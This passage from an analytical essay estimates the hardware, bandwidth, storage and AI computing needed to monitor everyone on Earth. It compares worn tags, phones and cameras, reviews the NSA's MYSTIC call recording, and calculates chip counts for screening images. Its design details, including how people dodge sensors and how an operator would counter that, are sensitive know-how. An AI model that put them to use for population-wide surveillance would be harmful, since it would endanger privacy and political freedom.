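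Phones are the cheapest option because most people already own one. Dividing 4.8 billion phones by 1.09 billion shipments a year suggests that a phone lasts about 4.4 years, and *Global Smartphone Replacement Market 2026* (Shabeer, 2026) reports that people are keeping their phones longer. At IDC's average price of $586 for 2026, owners pay about $133 per phone per year, almost as much as Bostrom's $140 for the entire system. The operator would have to buy phones only for the 3.2 billion people who have no internet device of their own.

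The GSMA has called for very cheap smartphones, and Tech-ish's *Connecting the Next Billion* (2025) discusses a target of $30. If each phone lasted four years, the extra phones would cost $24 billion a year at that price, or $3 for each of eight billion people. At $100 per phone, the annual cost would be $10 per person. Supplying the phones would be difficult because the operator would need 800 million extra phones a year, while Baburajan reports that shipments of phones under $200 will fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. Recording sound at 0.05 watts would use only about 6 percent of a phone's battery each day.

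A tag needs no screen, but it needs more cameras than a very cheap phone. Its price would probably fall between the $30 target for a phone and the $300 or more that smart glasses cost. If each tag cost $100 and lasted three years, the total would be $267 billion a year, or $33 per person.

| Design | Devices | Price each | Life | New devices per year | Yearly cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
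| Fixed cameras | 12 billion | $60 indoors, $500 outdoors | 5 years | 2.4 billion | $29 |
| Phones as microphones | 3.2 billion, plus those in use | $30 to $100 | 4 years | 800 million | $3 to $10 |
| Worn tag | 8 billion | $100 | 3 years | 2.7 billion | $33 |

At $300, the tag would cost $100 per person per year. Whatever the price, the operator would need 2.7 billion tags a year, which is 2.8 times the number of phones that IDC expects manufacturers to ship in 2027 and about 270 times the number of smart glasses shipped in 2025.

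Bostrom's system needs both tags and indoor sensors. The tags and the 11 billion indoor cameras would together cost about $50 per person per year, more than a third of his $140 estimate. Considered alone, this is affordable, and it is much less than the $315 a year that interpreting the images would cost at Patel's price.

The designs also differ in how easily people can avoid them. Anyone can leave a phone in a drawer before a private meeting. The operator might notice that several phones had gone silent at the same time, but it would not hear what their owners said. A resident can hang a towel over a fixed camera. A tag would show when its wearer had covered it or taken it off, as long as somebody could come and check. Phones may be enough for a ruler who wants to hear most political conversations, but not for Bostrom's system, which has to catch the few people trying hardest to avoid it.

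### The people who are hardest to reach

The cost of covering a person varies widely around the averages. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, reports that 2 billion people are offline in 2026. Among people aged ten and over, 84 percent own a mobile phone of some kind, but only 57 percent do in low-income countries.

Using phones as microphones would miss more people than the ITU counts as offline. GSMA (2025) found that 3.1 billion people lived within range of mobile internet but didn't use it. This is higher than the ITU figure mainly because the GSMA counts people as online only if they use their own device, while the ITU also counts those who go online in other ways, such as on a shared computer. About 2 billion of the 3.1 billion have no device that can go online, and the rest have one but don't use it to go online, according to BusinessDay's *Rising smartphone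 costs in developing nations identified as a major barrier*. Supplying free devices at the prices above would cover many of these people.

Covering people who have no signal would cost more. ITU estimates that 97 percent of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G network. The other 240 million or so would need new masts or satellite links. Suppose a satellite terminal costs $300, lasts three years and needs a $50 monthly subscription, for a total of $700 a year. If 50 villagers share it, the cost is $14 each. For a family of five living alone, it is $140 each, which is Bostrom's whole budget per person and leaves nothing for the tag. One terminal for every 50 people would mean 4.8 million terminals, about half the number of satellite broadband subscriptions (10 million) that Ericsson counted at the end of 2025.

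Roughly 700 million people have no electricity at home. A tag would be fairly easy to power there, since sampled watching uses 2.6 watt-hours a day and a one-watt solar panel produces about 4 watt-hours in four hours of full sun. Fixed cameras would be much harder to power. Four 3-watt cameras would use 288 watt-hours a day, so the house would need a panel of at least 72 watts and a battery to run them all night.

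Young children are harder to tag because an infant can't charge a tag and a cord around the neck could strangle one. About 1.3 billion people are under ten, and half of them are under five. Exempting everyone under five would reduce the cost of the tags by about 8 percent. The operator would lose very little, since infants pose no threat and an adult with a tag is usually nearby, but it would no longer be monitoring every living person.

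Perhaps 200 groups, most of them in the Amazon, avoid all contact with outsiders and could not be covered without serious harm. Giving them tags would require force and would expose them to diseases that have killed large parts of other such groups soon after contact.

Whether these gaps matter depends on what the system is for. A ruler who fears a coup could ignore most remote villages. They matter more if the aim is to prevent mass destruction, because at Bostrom's rate of more than one person in a million, the 240 million people without a signal would include more than 240 who would destroy a city if it were easy. These people might lack the equipment, but someone who had it could move to an area without a signal to escape the sensors. The operator would therefore have to watch empty places as well as the people who live in remote ones.

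### Looking from above

Satellites and aircraft can cover land where nobody has installed cameras or microphones. *Petapixel cameras won’t exist soon* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, considers whether they could monitor everyone. A commenter on the post calculates that at a resolution of 10 centimetres, one square kilometre takes 100 million pixels, so New York City's 778 square kilometres take about 78 billion. At that resolution, a person seen from above is a blob about five pixels wide.

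Recognising faces takes much finer detail. The commenter suggests about 3 millimetres per pixel, which requires roughly 1,100 times as many pixels, or 86 trillion for New York. A petapixel camera, with a thousand trillion pixels, could cover about 9,000 square kilometres at this resolution. Covering the United States would take about a thousand such cameras, although the post's author agrees in the discussion that one could do it.

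Light spreads out as it passes through a lens or reflects off a mirror, which limits the detail a telescope can distinguish no matter how many pixels its camera has. The smallest distinguishable detail is about 1.22 times the wavelength of the light, multiplied by the distance and divided by the width of the mirror. A 3-metre mirror on a satellite 500 kilometres up can distinguish details of about 11 centimetres in green light. To distinguish 3 millimetres, the mirror would have to be about 110 metres wide, compared with 2.4 metres for the main mirror of the Hubble Space Telescope.

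A satellite at that height also passes over a city in a few minutes, so an uninterrupted view would require many satellites. A satellite in geostationary orbit stays above the same point on the equator, but it is 36,000 kilometres away and would need a mirror about 240 metres wide to distinguish details 10 centimetres apart.

Aircraft and drones are close enough to avoid much of this difficulty. From 5 kilometres up, a lens about 1.1 metres wide could in theory distinguish details 3 millimetres across. But a camera directly overhead captures hair and hats, and one angled from the side captures faces only where no building blocks the view. Aircraft also need fuel or charging, and thousands of them would have to fly in shifts over each large city.

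Clouds cover about half of the world's land at any moment, and ordinary cameras record little at night. Radar works through cloud and darkness, but it can't recognise a face. Roofs are a bigger obstacle than cloud or darkness. Americans spend around nine-tenths of their time in buildings or vehicles, where they can't be seen from above.

Overhead images are more useful for watching places that should be empty. A satellite that passes once a day can show a new track, building or vehicle in a forest where nobody lives, and the operator can send a drone or a patrol to check. This would be far cheaper than covering the forest with sensors, but it would locate a camp without showing what the people in it were doing.

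## Sending and storing the recordings

Recordings are useful to the operator only if a model can interpret them. The device can either run the model itself and send only the results, or send the recordings over a network to a data centre. The choice matters much more for video than for text, because a year of one person's video takes up about 100,000 times as much space as a year of transcripts.

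### How much data eight billion people would produce

Video at 1 megabit a second takes 10.8 gigabytes a day for each person, or 3.94 terabytes a year. For eight billion people, that comes to 31.5 zettabytes a year. The other rows use the same calculation, with 100 kilobytes per image, 16 kilobits a second for compressed sound and five bytes per token of text.

| Recording | Per person per day | Per person per year | 8 billion people per year |
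|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 10.8 GB | 3.94 TB | 31.5 ZB |
| One image every second | 8.6 GB | 3.15 TB | 25.2 ZB |
| One image every ten seconds | 864 MB | 315 GB | 2.5 ZB |
| Sound | 173 MB | 63 GB | 0.5 ZB |
| Transcripts | 100 KB | 37 MB | 0.0003 ZB |

Sending one image every second takes almost as much data as sending video, even though video has many more frames, because video compression mostly stores what has changed since the previous frame, while separate images repeat the whole scene. In *Recording Everything* (2011), the electrical engineer John Villasenor estimated that a standard-resolution surveillance camera taking five frames a second would produce about 1 megabit a second, and a high-definition camera taking 30 frames a second would produce 2 to 5 megabits a second or more. Compression has improved since then, and an operator who wanted continuous monitoring could save a lot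 of data by sending the images as low-frame-rate video.

The figure for sound covers all 24 hours, including silence and sleep. At 150 words a minute, 12,700 words take about 85 minutes to say. If the device recorded only its owner's speech, the figure would fall by 94 percent, to 0.03 zettabytes.

Location data takes up very little space. Villasenor allows 75 bits for a position accurate to about 15 feet. If each person's position were recorded every five minutes, a year of data for all eight billion people would fit on fewer than 300 large hard disks.

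### Why upload capacity runs out first

ITU's *Mobile broadband traffic is growing faster* (2025) estimates that fixed lines carried 7.3 zettabytes of internet traffic in 2025 and mobile networks carried 1.5. Fixed traffic has grown by an average of 16 percent a year since 2021, and mobile traffic by 19 percent. At those rates, the total would be about 10 zettabytes in 2026. This figure is rough because only 29 percent of countries gave ITU data on fixed traffic and 37 percent on mobile traffic.

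Sampled watching would add a quarter to the world's internet traffic, which is about a year and a half of normal growth. But monitoring data would be uploaded, and most internet traffic is downloads, because users watch far more video than they send. Uploads typically make up 10 percent of traffic on mobile networks (Ericsson, 2026). These networks carried 229 exabytes a month in the third quarter of 2026 (an exabyte is a thousandth of a zettabyte), so their uploads come to about 0.27 zettabytes a year.

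| Recording | Compared with all internet traffic | Compared with mobile uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 3.1 times | 115 times |
| One image every second | 2.5 times | 92 times |
| One image every ten seconds | 25% | 9 times |
| Sound | 5% | 1.8 times |
| Transcripts | 0.003% | 0.1% |

Mobile networks have less capacity for uploads than for downloads, partly because phones transmit at low power. A phone typically transmits at no more than about 0.2 watts, to save its battery and limit its owner's exposure to radio waves, while a mast can use a hundred watts or more. Many 5G networks also use the same frequencies in both directions and reserve about three-quarters of the time for downloads. Operators could split the time equally and roughly double their upload capacity, but downloads would get slower, and neighbouring networks would have to make the same change to avoid interfering with one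 another.

Ericsson's *The rise of uplink demand in AI-driven mobile networks* (2026) reports that users at the edge of a mast's range already get very slow uploads, and that today's networks can't support devices that upload all the time. It models a typical urban area with 1,155 subscribers per square kilometre. In its medium scenario, uploads triple between 2025 and 2031, with 7 percent of subscribers using smart glasses for 28 minutes a day. Monitoring everyone by video, 24 hours a day, would take 1,155 megabits a second per square kilometre, while Ericsson's most demanding scenario for 2031 stays below 250. Sampled watching would take 92, which a network built for that scenario might carry if people used it less for other things.

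The load would also be much heavier than average in crowded places. According to Ericsson's *Mobile traffic growth outlook*, demand in dense urban areas can be up to 1,000 times demand in rural ones. If 100,000 people gathered in one square kilometre for a protest, sampled watching would need 8 gigabits a second and video would need 100. The network would be most likely to fail at gatherings like this, which a ruler would most want to watch. The tags could save their images and send them later, or the operator could use only a few of the images, since many would show the same crowd.

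Wi-Fi would relieve mobile networks of most of the load, since people spend most of their time indoors. If mobile networks carried about a sixth of the recordings, as they do of internet traffic today, sampled watching would amount to 1.5 times their current uploads instead of nine times. Video would still amount to 19 times. A family of four would upload 4 megabits of video a second from home, which most modern fixed lines can carry. But over a month that is 1,300 gigabytes, more than twice the ITU's average of 505 gigabytes of total traffic for a fixed connection in a high-income country. Internet providers also share capacity among neighbours because they don't expect everyone to upload at once, as continuous video would require.

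Wi-Fi would help much less in poor countries, where few homes have a fixed line. An average mobile subscription in a low-income country uses 2.2 gigabytes a month. Sampled watching would add 26 gigabytes, almost all of it over mobile networks. Even recording speech would add 5 gigabytes if the device sent the audio, more than tripling the traffic. Sending transcripts instead would add only 3 megabytes.

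The cost of sending the data is hard to estimate. Mobile operators collect roughly $1.1 trillion a year, or about 40 cents per gigabyte they carry. At that rate, sending everything over mobile networks would cost $25 per person per year for sound, $126 for sampled watching and almost $1,600 for video. If Wi-Fi carried five-sixths of the data at no extra charge, the cost would be $4 for sound, $21 for sampled watching and about $260 for video. These estimates could be too low, because uploads use the scarcer part of the network, or too high, because data gets cheaper as networks grow. Ericsson's *Mobile traffic update* shows monthly traffic rising from just over 30 exabytes in mid-2019 to 220 in mid-2026, and operators' revenue has risen far less.

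Phone companies may build much of the extra capacity anyway. In 2025, uploads grew faster than downloads at 43 of the 55 operators whose networks Ericsson measured. In *Beyond Download Speeds*, GSMA Intelligence expects the gap between the two to keep narrowing as people send more voice, images and video to AI assistants. If uploads triple every six years, as in Ericsson's medium scenario, they will reach nine times their present level in the late 2030s. A government that wanted sampled watching sooner, or wanted video, would have to pay for masts, cables and radio equipment that ordinary customers don't need.

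An operator who could wait for the recordings would need less new equipment. Networks have to handle their busiest hour, which leaves spare capacity at night, so a tag could upload the day's images while its owner slept.

### What a year of storage would cost

Hard disks hold most of the data in data centres. Manufacturers ship roughly 2 zettabytes of them a year, along with about 1 zettabyte of flash memory, the kind in phones, and less than 0.1 zettabytes of tape. All the storage in use in the world can hold perhaps 10 zettabytes, and most of it already holds data. A year of video of everyone would fill about 16 years' output of hard disks. A year of sampled watching would fill 15 months' output, a year of sound would fill three months' output, and a year of transcripts would fill less than two hours' output.

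In mid-2025, large hard disks cost about $15 a terabyte and tape cartridges about $5. AI data centres then bought disks faster than manufacturers could make them, and by early 2026 the retail prices of many popular disks had risen by 40 to 50 percent. Flash memory also became more expensive, in the same shortage that has raised phone prices. The costs in the table are for one copy of a year's recordings, at assumed prices of $25 a terabyte for disk and $6 for tape. At the mid-2025 disk price, the disk costs would be 40 percent lower.

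| Recording | Disk, per person | Disk, 8 billion people | Tape, per person | Tape, 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | $99 | $788 billion | $24 | $189 billion |
| One image every second | $79 | $631 billion | $19 | $151 billion |
| One image every ten seconds | $8 | $63 billion | $1.90 | $15 billion |
| Sound | $1.60 | $13 billion | $0.40 | $3 billion |
| Transcripts | $0.001 | $7 million | $0.0002 | $2 million |

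These prices don't include servers, buildings or backup copies, which could easily double the total cost of disk storage. Storing the video would take about a billion 30-terabyte disks. At 10 watts each, they would draw about 10 gigawatts, or 1.3 watts per person. Tape needs no power while it is stored, but finding a recording can take minutes because a machine has to fetch the cartridge and wind the tape to the right place.

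Nobody could buy the 31.5 zettabytes of disks needed to store the video, because they don't exist. At $25 a terabyte they would cost $788 billion, about 0.6 percent of world GDP in 2026, so the world could afford even the video if enough disks were available at that price. But much smaller orders have raised prices by 40 to 50 percent, and a government that tried to buy 16 years' output at once would drive prices far higher and leave other buyers with nothing.

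Tape is the cheapest way to store the video, but at present output, manufacturers would need more than 400 years to make enough. Only two companies, Fujifilm and Sony, make the tape for the most common type of cartridge. They could build more factories, but that would take years, and they would want a guarantee of continued orders. Sampled watching would need about 36 years' output of tape, so it would have to use disks instead, and it would need more than a year's supply of them.

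### Early forecasts and the recording of whole countries

When Villasenor wrote in 2011, storage looked likely to become almost free. The price of hard disks had been falling tenfold about every four years since the 1980s, and had reached about $50 a terabyte. He assumed that a person spends an hour a day on the phone and that the sound takes 20 kilobits a second, so a year of one person's calls would take 3.3 gigabytes. A year of calls by the 15 million people over 14 in Syria would fill about 50,000 terabytes, or $2.5 million worth of disks. He calculated that if the trend continued, the cost would fall to $250,000 by 2016 and $25,000 by 2020.

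He made a similar forecast for Chongqing in China, which was planning up to 500,000 cameras for 12 million people. At 3 megabits a second per camera, storing a year of video would have cost about $300 million in 2011, which he considered prohibitive. He expected this to fall to $3 million by 2020, or 25 cents per resident.

Disk prices fell more slowly than Villasenor predicted. His forecasts imply a price of 50 cents a terabyte in 2020, but disks cost about $20. Storing a year of Syrian calls would have cost about $1 million and storing the Chongqing video almost $120 million, both about 40 times what he predicted. At $25 a terabyte today, the video would cost $12 per resident. His conclusion about calls still holds because $1 million is a trivial sum for a government, but his conclusion about video does not. Operators must still choose, as he described, between keeping good images for a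 short time and keeping poor ones for longer.

Brewster Kahle, founder of the Internet Archive, a digital library, wrote its *Cost to Store All US Phonecalls Made in a Year* (2013) soon after the first Edward Snowden leaks. He assumed that each of 315 million Americans spent 300 minutes a month on calls, basing the minutes on his own family's use. He halved the total because each call has two sides, and allowed 8,000 bytes a second for uncompressed sound, which gave 272 petabytes a year (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). At the $100,000 a petabyte that his library was paying, the storage would cost $27 million. Electricity would cost about $1.8 million a year, and the equipment would fit in less than 5,000 square feet.

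Kahle concluded that neither money nor technology would prevent such a project. A commenter on his post objected that storage was the smallest part of the cost. Phone companies didn't routinely record calls, so someone would have to install equipment to copy them, pay for lines to carry the copies and analyse them. The commenter suggested analysing calls at the points where the network handled them and forwarding only the interesting ones.

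The National Security Agency (NSA) recorded all the calls in at least one foreign country, but no public evidence shows that the US government recorded all domestic calls. Gellman and Soltani (2014), in *NSA Surveillance Program Reaches ‘Into the Past’ to Retrieve, Replay Phone Calls*, described the foreign programme, MYSTIC, using documents from Snowden and accounts from people who knew the programme. Its recording tool, RETRO, reached full capacity in the first country in 2011, the same year that Villasenor predicted such systems would be feasible within a few years. RETRO kept every call for 30 days and then overwrote it. Analysts listened to less than 1 percent of the calls, but sent millions of clips a month to long-term storage.

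The Intercept's *Data Pirates of the Caribbean* identified the Bahamas as one of two countries where the NSA was recording every mobile call. The agency apparently used access that the Bahamas had granted for ordinary American drug investigations, without telling the Bahamian government. The Bahamas had fewer than 400,000 residents, and an NSA document described the operation there as a test bed. The system processed more than 100 million "call events" a day across both countries. In one success it reported internally, the agency found someone who had arranged to send marijuana from Mexico through the US postal service.

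If each event was a two-minute call at 16 kilobits a second, the calls would take up roughly 24 terabytes a day, or 720 terabytes over 30 days. At the 2011 price, disks to hold that much would have cost about $36,000. By comparison, the defence contractor General Dynamics had an eight-year, $51 million contract to process data from MYSTIC and other NSA sources.

Moving the calls was harder than storing them. Sending all of them to the United States would have taken a steady 2.2 gigabits a second. Gellman and Soltani quote a programme officer who wrote in the first year that the project was "collecting and sending home far more than the bandwidth could handle". Because the calls were stored for 30 days, analysts could leave most of them where they were and retrieve only the ones they wanted. They found these by searching the records of who had called whom and when, according to the Benton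 Institute's *How the NSA turns back the clock on phone taps*. With automatic transcription, they could now search for what people said.

### How long to keep the recordings

If a system overwrites old recordings, the storage it needs depends on how long it keeps each one.

| Kept for | Video | One image every ten seconds | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.09 ZB | 0.007 ZB | 0.001 ZB |
| 30 days | 2.6 ZB | 0.2 ZB | 0.04 ZB |
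| 1 year | 31.5 ZB | 2.5 ZB | 0.5 ZB |
| 10 years | 315 ZB | 25 ZB | 5 ZB |

If a disk lasts five years, keeping video for 30 days costs about $1.60 per person per year. Keeping it for ten years costs $197 per person per year, which is more than Bostrom's budget for the whole system. Even keeping video for 30 days would take more disks than manufacturers make in a year. Keeping sampled images for 30 days would take about five weeks of disk production and cost 13 cents per person per year.

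Short retention limits how far back the operator can search. If police arrested an unknown demonstrator, a 30-day store would let them search only the last month of that person's calls, journeys and meetings, while a permanent archive, which Villasenor compares to a time machine, would let them go back years. A permanent archive also lets a government keep encrypted messages until it obtains the keys or learns to break the encryption.

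### Sending results instead of recordings

Processing recordings on the device reduces the data much more than compression can. A transcript takes up about 1,700 times less space than the sound it comes from. A 50-token note about an image takes 250 bytes, 400 times less than the image. With a note for every image, sampled watching would produce 0.006 zettabytes a year instead of 2.5. The device could reduce this further by writing a note only when something changed, since one note is enough for hours of sleep. These reductions depend on the device having enough computing power and electricity to run the model.

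This saving leaves nobody able to check the results against the original recordings. Suppose the hospital pharmacist's tag records that she handed a colleague a small packet, and a month later the hospital finds that some morphine is missing. An investigator with the image could read the label on the packet or have a better model analyze the image again, but neither is possible with only the note. Transcripts lose tone of voice and background noise, and a wrongly transcribed name can make a harmless conversation look suspicious. Such errors are more common in languages with little training data.

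The operator could avoid some of these losses by leaving the originals on the device for a while, much as the NSA left calls in the country where it recorded them. A phone with 128 gigabytes of free space could hold 12 days of video, five months of sampled images or two years of sound. Giving everyone another 128 gigabytes of flash memory would take about a year of the world's flash production, but the originals would use the network only if someone asked for them.

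If each device sent its transcripts, a note about every image and the most suspicious-looking 1% of images, it would upload about 4 gigabytes per person per year, or 11 megabytes a day. An average smartphone uses 25 gigabytes of data a month, according to Ericsson, and if a tenth of that is uploads, it already sends about 83 megabytes a day. Today's networks could therefore carry the extra data in most places that have a signal. A year of this data for all eight billion people would take up 0.03 zettabytes, less than the hard disk capacity that factories produce in a week, and the disks would cost about 10 cents per person.

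The weakness of this design is that the person under surveillance would hold the only copy of most images. Someone building a bomb could crush the tag before anyone asked for the originals. The operator would notice that the tag had stopped transmitting and would still have its notes, but a note about a man mixing white powder in a kitchen could describe making either explosives or food.

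## The computing needed to interpret the recordings

The number of arithmetic operations a model needs to process an image or a sentence depends mainly on the model's size, whether it runs in a data centre or on a phone. We can therefore estimate how many chips each level of monitoring needs without relying on prices.

### From tokens to chips

A model consists of numbers called parameters, which its developers set through training. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter it uses by a number derived from the input and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter. Many models use only a small part of their parameters for any one token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a newsletter from a research institute that tracks AI, gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active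 at a time. The active parameters determine the number of chips:

*chips = people × tokens per second for each person × 2 × active parameters ÷ usable speed of one chip*

An H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses 8-bit speed to convert other chips into H100-equivalents because AI companies now widely use 8-bit numbers for inference. In practice, chips never reach their peak speed because they spend part of the time waiting for data. At 40 percent of that speed, an H100 performs 792 trillion useful operations per second.

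A model with ten billion active parameters performs 20 billion operations per token, so one H100 can process about 39,600 tokens a second. That is enough to listen to 171,000 people, watch 396 people by sampling or watch 40 continuously. Sampled watching of all eight billion people produces 800 billion tokens a second and requires 20 million H100s. The table shows the same calculation for a smaller model and two larger ones.

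| Active parameters | Listening (reading only) | Sampled watching | Continuous watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 9,400 | 4 million | 40 million |
| 10 billion | 47,000 | 20 million | 202 million |
| 32 billion | 150,000 | 65 million | 647 million |
| 100 billion | 468,000 | 202 million | 2 billion |

The figures for listening are averages over the day. If people talked twice as much as average in the busiest hour and each region relied on its own computers, listening with the ten-billion model would take about 94,000 chips.

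The assumption that chips run at 40 percent of their peak speed is cautious. Epoch AI compared its own calculations with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design as K2.6, and found that chips reached 65 percent of their peak when computing speed was the limit. At that rate, sampled watching would take 12 million H100s. Epoch AI also estimates that a rack of 72 newer GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6 can write 400,000 tokens a second while reading eight times as many, so each chip reads or writes 50,000 tokens a second. The formula predicts 31,000, counting a GB200 as about 2.5 H100s. Much of the difference comes from the rack's use of 4-bit numbers, which the newer chips process twice as fast.

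### What the formula leaves out

Before a model can interpret an image, a separate network called an encoder has to turn the pixels into tokens. Suppose the encoder has 600 million parameters and processes four small patches of the image for every token it produces. That takes 4.8 billion operations per token, which adds 24 percent to the 20 billion the main model performs per token.

The formula also treats each image as if nothing had happened before it. To notice that the hospital pharmacist has visited the stockroom three times in an hour, a model has to compare each new token with earlier ones, a step called attention. Epoch AI gives the number of operations this takes for each new token:

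*2 × (key size + value size) × earlier tokens × heads × layers*

Keys and values are lists of numbers that the model stores for each earlier token. Each of the model's many layers makes several separate comparisons, called heads. A plausible model of this size has 36 layers, 32 heads per layer, and keys and values of 128 numbers each. For each new token, it would perform about 590,000 operations per earlier token. With 34,000 earlier tokens, which sampled watching produces in less than six minutes, attention takes as much computing as the rest of the model. If the model kept a whole day of images in its context, attention would take about 250 times as much computing as the rest of the model by the end of the day.

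Chips would run out of memory even sooner. Epoch AI calculates that Kimi K2.6 needs 280 megabytes to store the keys and values for 8,000 tokens, the equivalent of eight images. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and a model with ten billion parameters takes up about 10 gigabytes. If the chip served 396 people at once, the remaining 70 gigabytes would hold about five images per person, enough to cover 50 seconds of the day.

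An operator would do better to keep written notes about earlier images, even though the notes lose detail. At 50 tokens per note, an hour of notes comes to 18,000 tokens, and comparing new images with them adds about 53 percent to the computing.

Writing the notes also takes computing time. A model reads many tokens at once but writes them one at a time, and for each one the chip has to fetch parameters and stored keys and values from memory. Memory speed limits how fast the model writes, while computing speed limits how fast it reads. Epoch AI's figures imply that writing a token takes four times as long as reading one in theory, and almost nine times as long at the efficiencies it found in tests. Writing a 50-token note for each 1,000-token image would then add 20 to 43 percent to the chip time needed to read the image. Chips can recover some of this time by reading one person's image while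 they wait for the data needed to write another person's note.

Sampled watching takes roughly 40 million chips, twice the number the formula gives, when the computing includes encoding, looking back on an hour of notes and writing a new note for every image. If those chips ran at 65 percent of their peak instead of 40 percent, about 25 million would be enough. Twenty million is therefore a reasonable round figure, though probably a little low.

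### Transcribing speech

Listening also needs a speech model to produce the transcripts. The *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems on the same recordings, with the open models all running on an Nvidia A100, the H100's predecessor. OpenAI's Whisper Large v3 transcribes 146 seconds of speech per second. Parakeet, a small Nvidia model with 600 million parameters, transcribes 3,330 seconds of speech per second and makes slightly fewer errors in English.

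Better software can make the same model much faster. Chatterjee, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Token-and-Duration Transducer ASR Inference*, rewrote the programs that run Parakeet on an H100. They stopped processing the silence that pads short clips to equal length, switched to 8-bit numbers, merged neighbouring slices of sound that were nearly identical and removed parts of the network that contributed little. The speech processed each second rose from 3,511 to 50,058 seconds.

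People speak for about 85 minutes a day, so on average 470 million of the world's eight billion people are talking at any moment. Transcribing them would take 9,400 H100s at the faster speed, a fifth of the number needed to read the transcripts, and 134,000 at the original speed. Transcription would also use little energy. Chatterjee and colleagues measured 0.0135 joules per second of sound, so a chip would use as much energy on one person's daily speech as a ten-watt lamp uses in seven seconds.

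These figures assume that the device sends only its owner's speech. If the operator transcribed all 24 hours, including silence, the fast version would need 160,000 chips. The highest speed also depends on processing 1,024 clips together. Batching doesn't have to cause long delays, since batches of 128 clips took at most 55 milliseconds in 95 percent of cases on one set of recordings.

Language is a bigger problem, because this version of Parakeet covers only 25 European languages, which leaves out Mandarin, Hindi and Arabic. Meta's Omnilingual model covers 1,676 languages, but Srivastav and colleagues found that it transcribes only 66 seconds of speech per second. Transcribing everyone with it would take 7 million A100s, or about 2.2 million H100-equivalents. An operator would presumably use fast models for the major languages and slower models for the rest, and could try to speed up the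 slower ones.

Accuracy depends heavily on the recording. *Pushing the Limits of On-Device Streaming ASR* (2026) compared compact speech models and found that one of them, Parakeet, got 1.9 percent of words wrong in clear audiobook recordings, but about 11 percent in meetings and company earnings calls. At the higher rate, a transcript of one person's day would contain about 1,400 wrong words. The error rate would probably be higher still for a microphone in a pocket on a noisy street.

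### Why renting chips looks cheaper than buying tokens

At Patel's price of 10 cents per million tokens, sampled watching costs $315 per person per year. Renting the chips appears to cost much less. An H100 rents for $2.82 an hour in the index described in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis. At that rate, 20 million chips cost $499 billion a year, or $62 per person. At $2 an hour, they would cost $354 billion, or $44 per person.

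The gap is easier to see per token. An H100 that reads 39,600 tokens a second reads 142 million in an hour, so the rent comes to 2 cents per million tokens, a fifth of the list price. Three things could account for the difference:

- The encoder and the memory of earlier tokens take computing that the formula ignores. If these and other overheads double the work, the cost rises to 4 cents.
- The seller wants a profit. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of what it charges for its GPT models after paying to run them, which would bring the price to 8 cents.
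- Customers send fewer requests at night, but the seller pays for its chips around the clock. If the chips were busy 80 percent of the time, the price would have to be 10 cents.

Other combinations would fit equally well. Sellers rarely reveal how many active parameters a model has, and a model with five billion would cost half as much to run as one with ten billion.

A government with its own chips would avoid paying the seller's profit, and cameras on a fixed schedule would keep the chips busy all night. But the government would still have to do the additional work. With the doubled requirement, sampled watching costs $125 per person per year at 40 percent of peak speed and $77 at 65 percent. Both are within Bostrom's $140 for the whole system, although the higher figure leaves only $15 for tags, networks, storage and staff. Continuous watching costs ten times as much, which exceeds the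 $140. Listening costs 17 cents per person, including transcription with the fast version of Parakeet.

Kang (2025), in *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data*, gives a more extreme example of the same gap. Analysing a month of video from 100 cameras cost an estimated $380,000 on rented computers, $18 million (47 times as much) through a cloud company's image-recognition service and $630 million with human workers.

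However, an order for 20 million chips would probably raise the rental price, which ordinary commercial demand has already pushed up. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and customers who wanted chips without a contract found them sold out.

### Checking everything with a cheap model first

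Most images of most people show nothing of interest, so an operator could save computing with a screening cascade. *Scaling Video Analytics on Constrained Edge Nodes* (2019) traces the method to a detector that Viola and Jones built in 2001. *NoScope* (Kang, Emmons and colleagues, 2017) showed how much computing such cascades could save on video.

A NoScope user chooses a camera and a type of object, such as buses at one crossing in Taipei. A large network labels part of the video, and the system uses those labels to train a much smaller network for that camera and object. The system uses a simple comparison to skip any image that looks almost the same as a recent one. The small network then classifies the clear cases, and the system sends only the uncertain ones to the large network. NoScope processed video at 265 to 15,500 times real time, with accuracy within 1 to 5 percent of the large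 network's.

Those savings depend on a fixed camera and a narrow question. A worn tag moves with its owner, so successive images differ even when nothing is happening. Filtering out images without people would save almost nothing, since nearly every image would contain someone. *MultiScope* (2021) notes that a filter that drops empty images provides no speedup when a scene is so busy that no images are empty. The filter would have to look for suspicious behaviour instead, which is much harder to recognise than a bus.

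The average cost of a cascade follows a simple formula:

*cost per image = cost of the filter + share passed on × cost of the larger model*

Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2025) used this formula to design Cerberus, a system for detecting unusual events. On one Nvidia L40S chip, their filter took 0.84 seconds to process ten images, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that describes images in words, took 8.48 seconds. If the filter passed on 1 percent of images, the average would be 0.92 seconds per ten images, about nine times faster than using the larger model alone. Passing on fewer images would hardly help, because the filter already accounts for most of that time. Cerberus saves more time by first discarding images in which nothing moves. When 1 percent of images showed something unusual, it processed 57.68 images a second, 152 times as many as its baseline, with an accuracy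 score 2.8 percent lower.

Suppose a filter model with two billion active parameters checks every image sampled worldwide and passes some on to a model with 100 billion.

| Share passed on | Chips for the filter | Chips for the larger model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4 million | 0.2 million | 4.2 million |
| 1% | 4 million | 2 million | 6 million |
| 10% | 4 million | 20 million | 24 million |
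| 33% | 4 million | 67 million | 71 million |
| Everything, with no filter | 0 | 202 million | 202 million |

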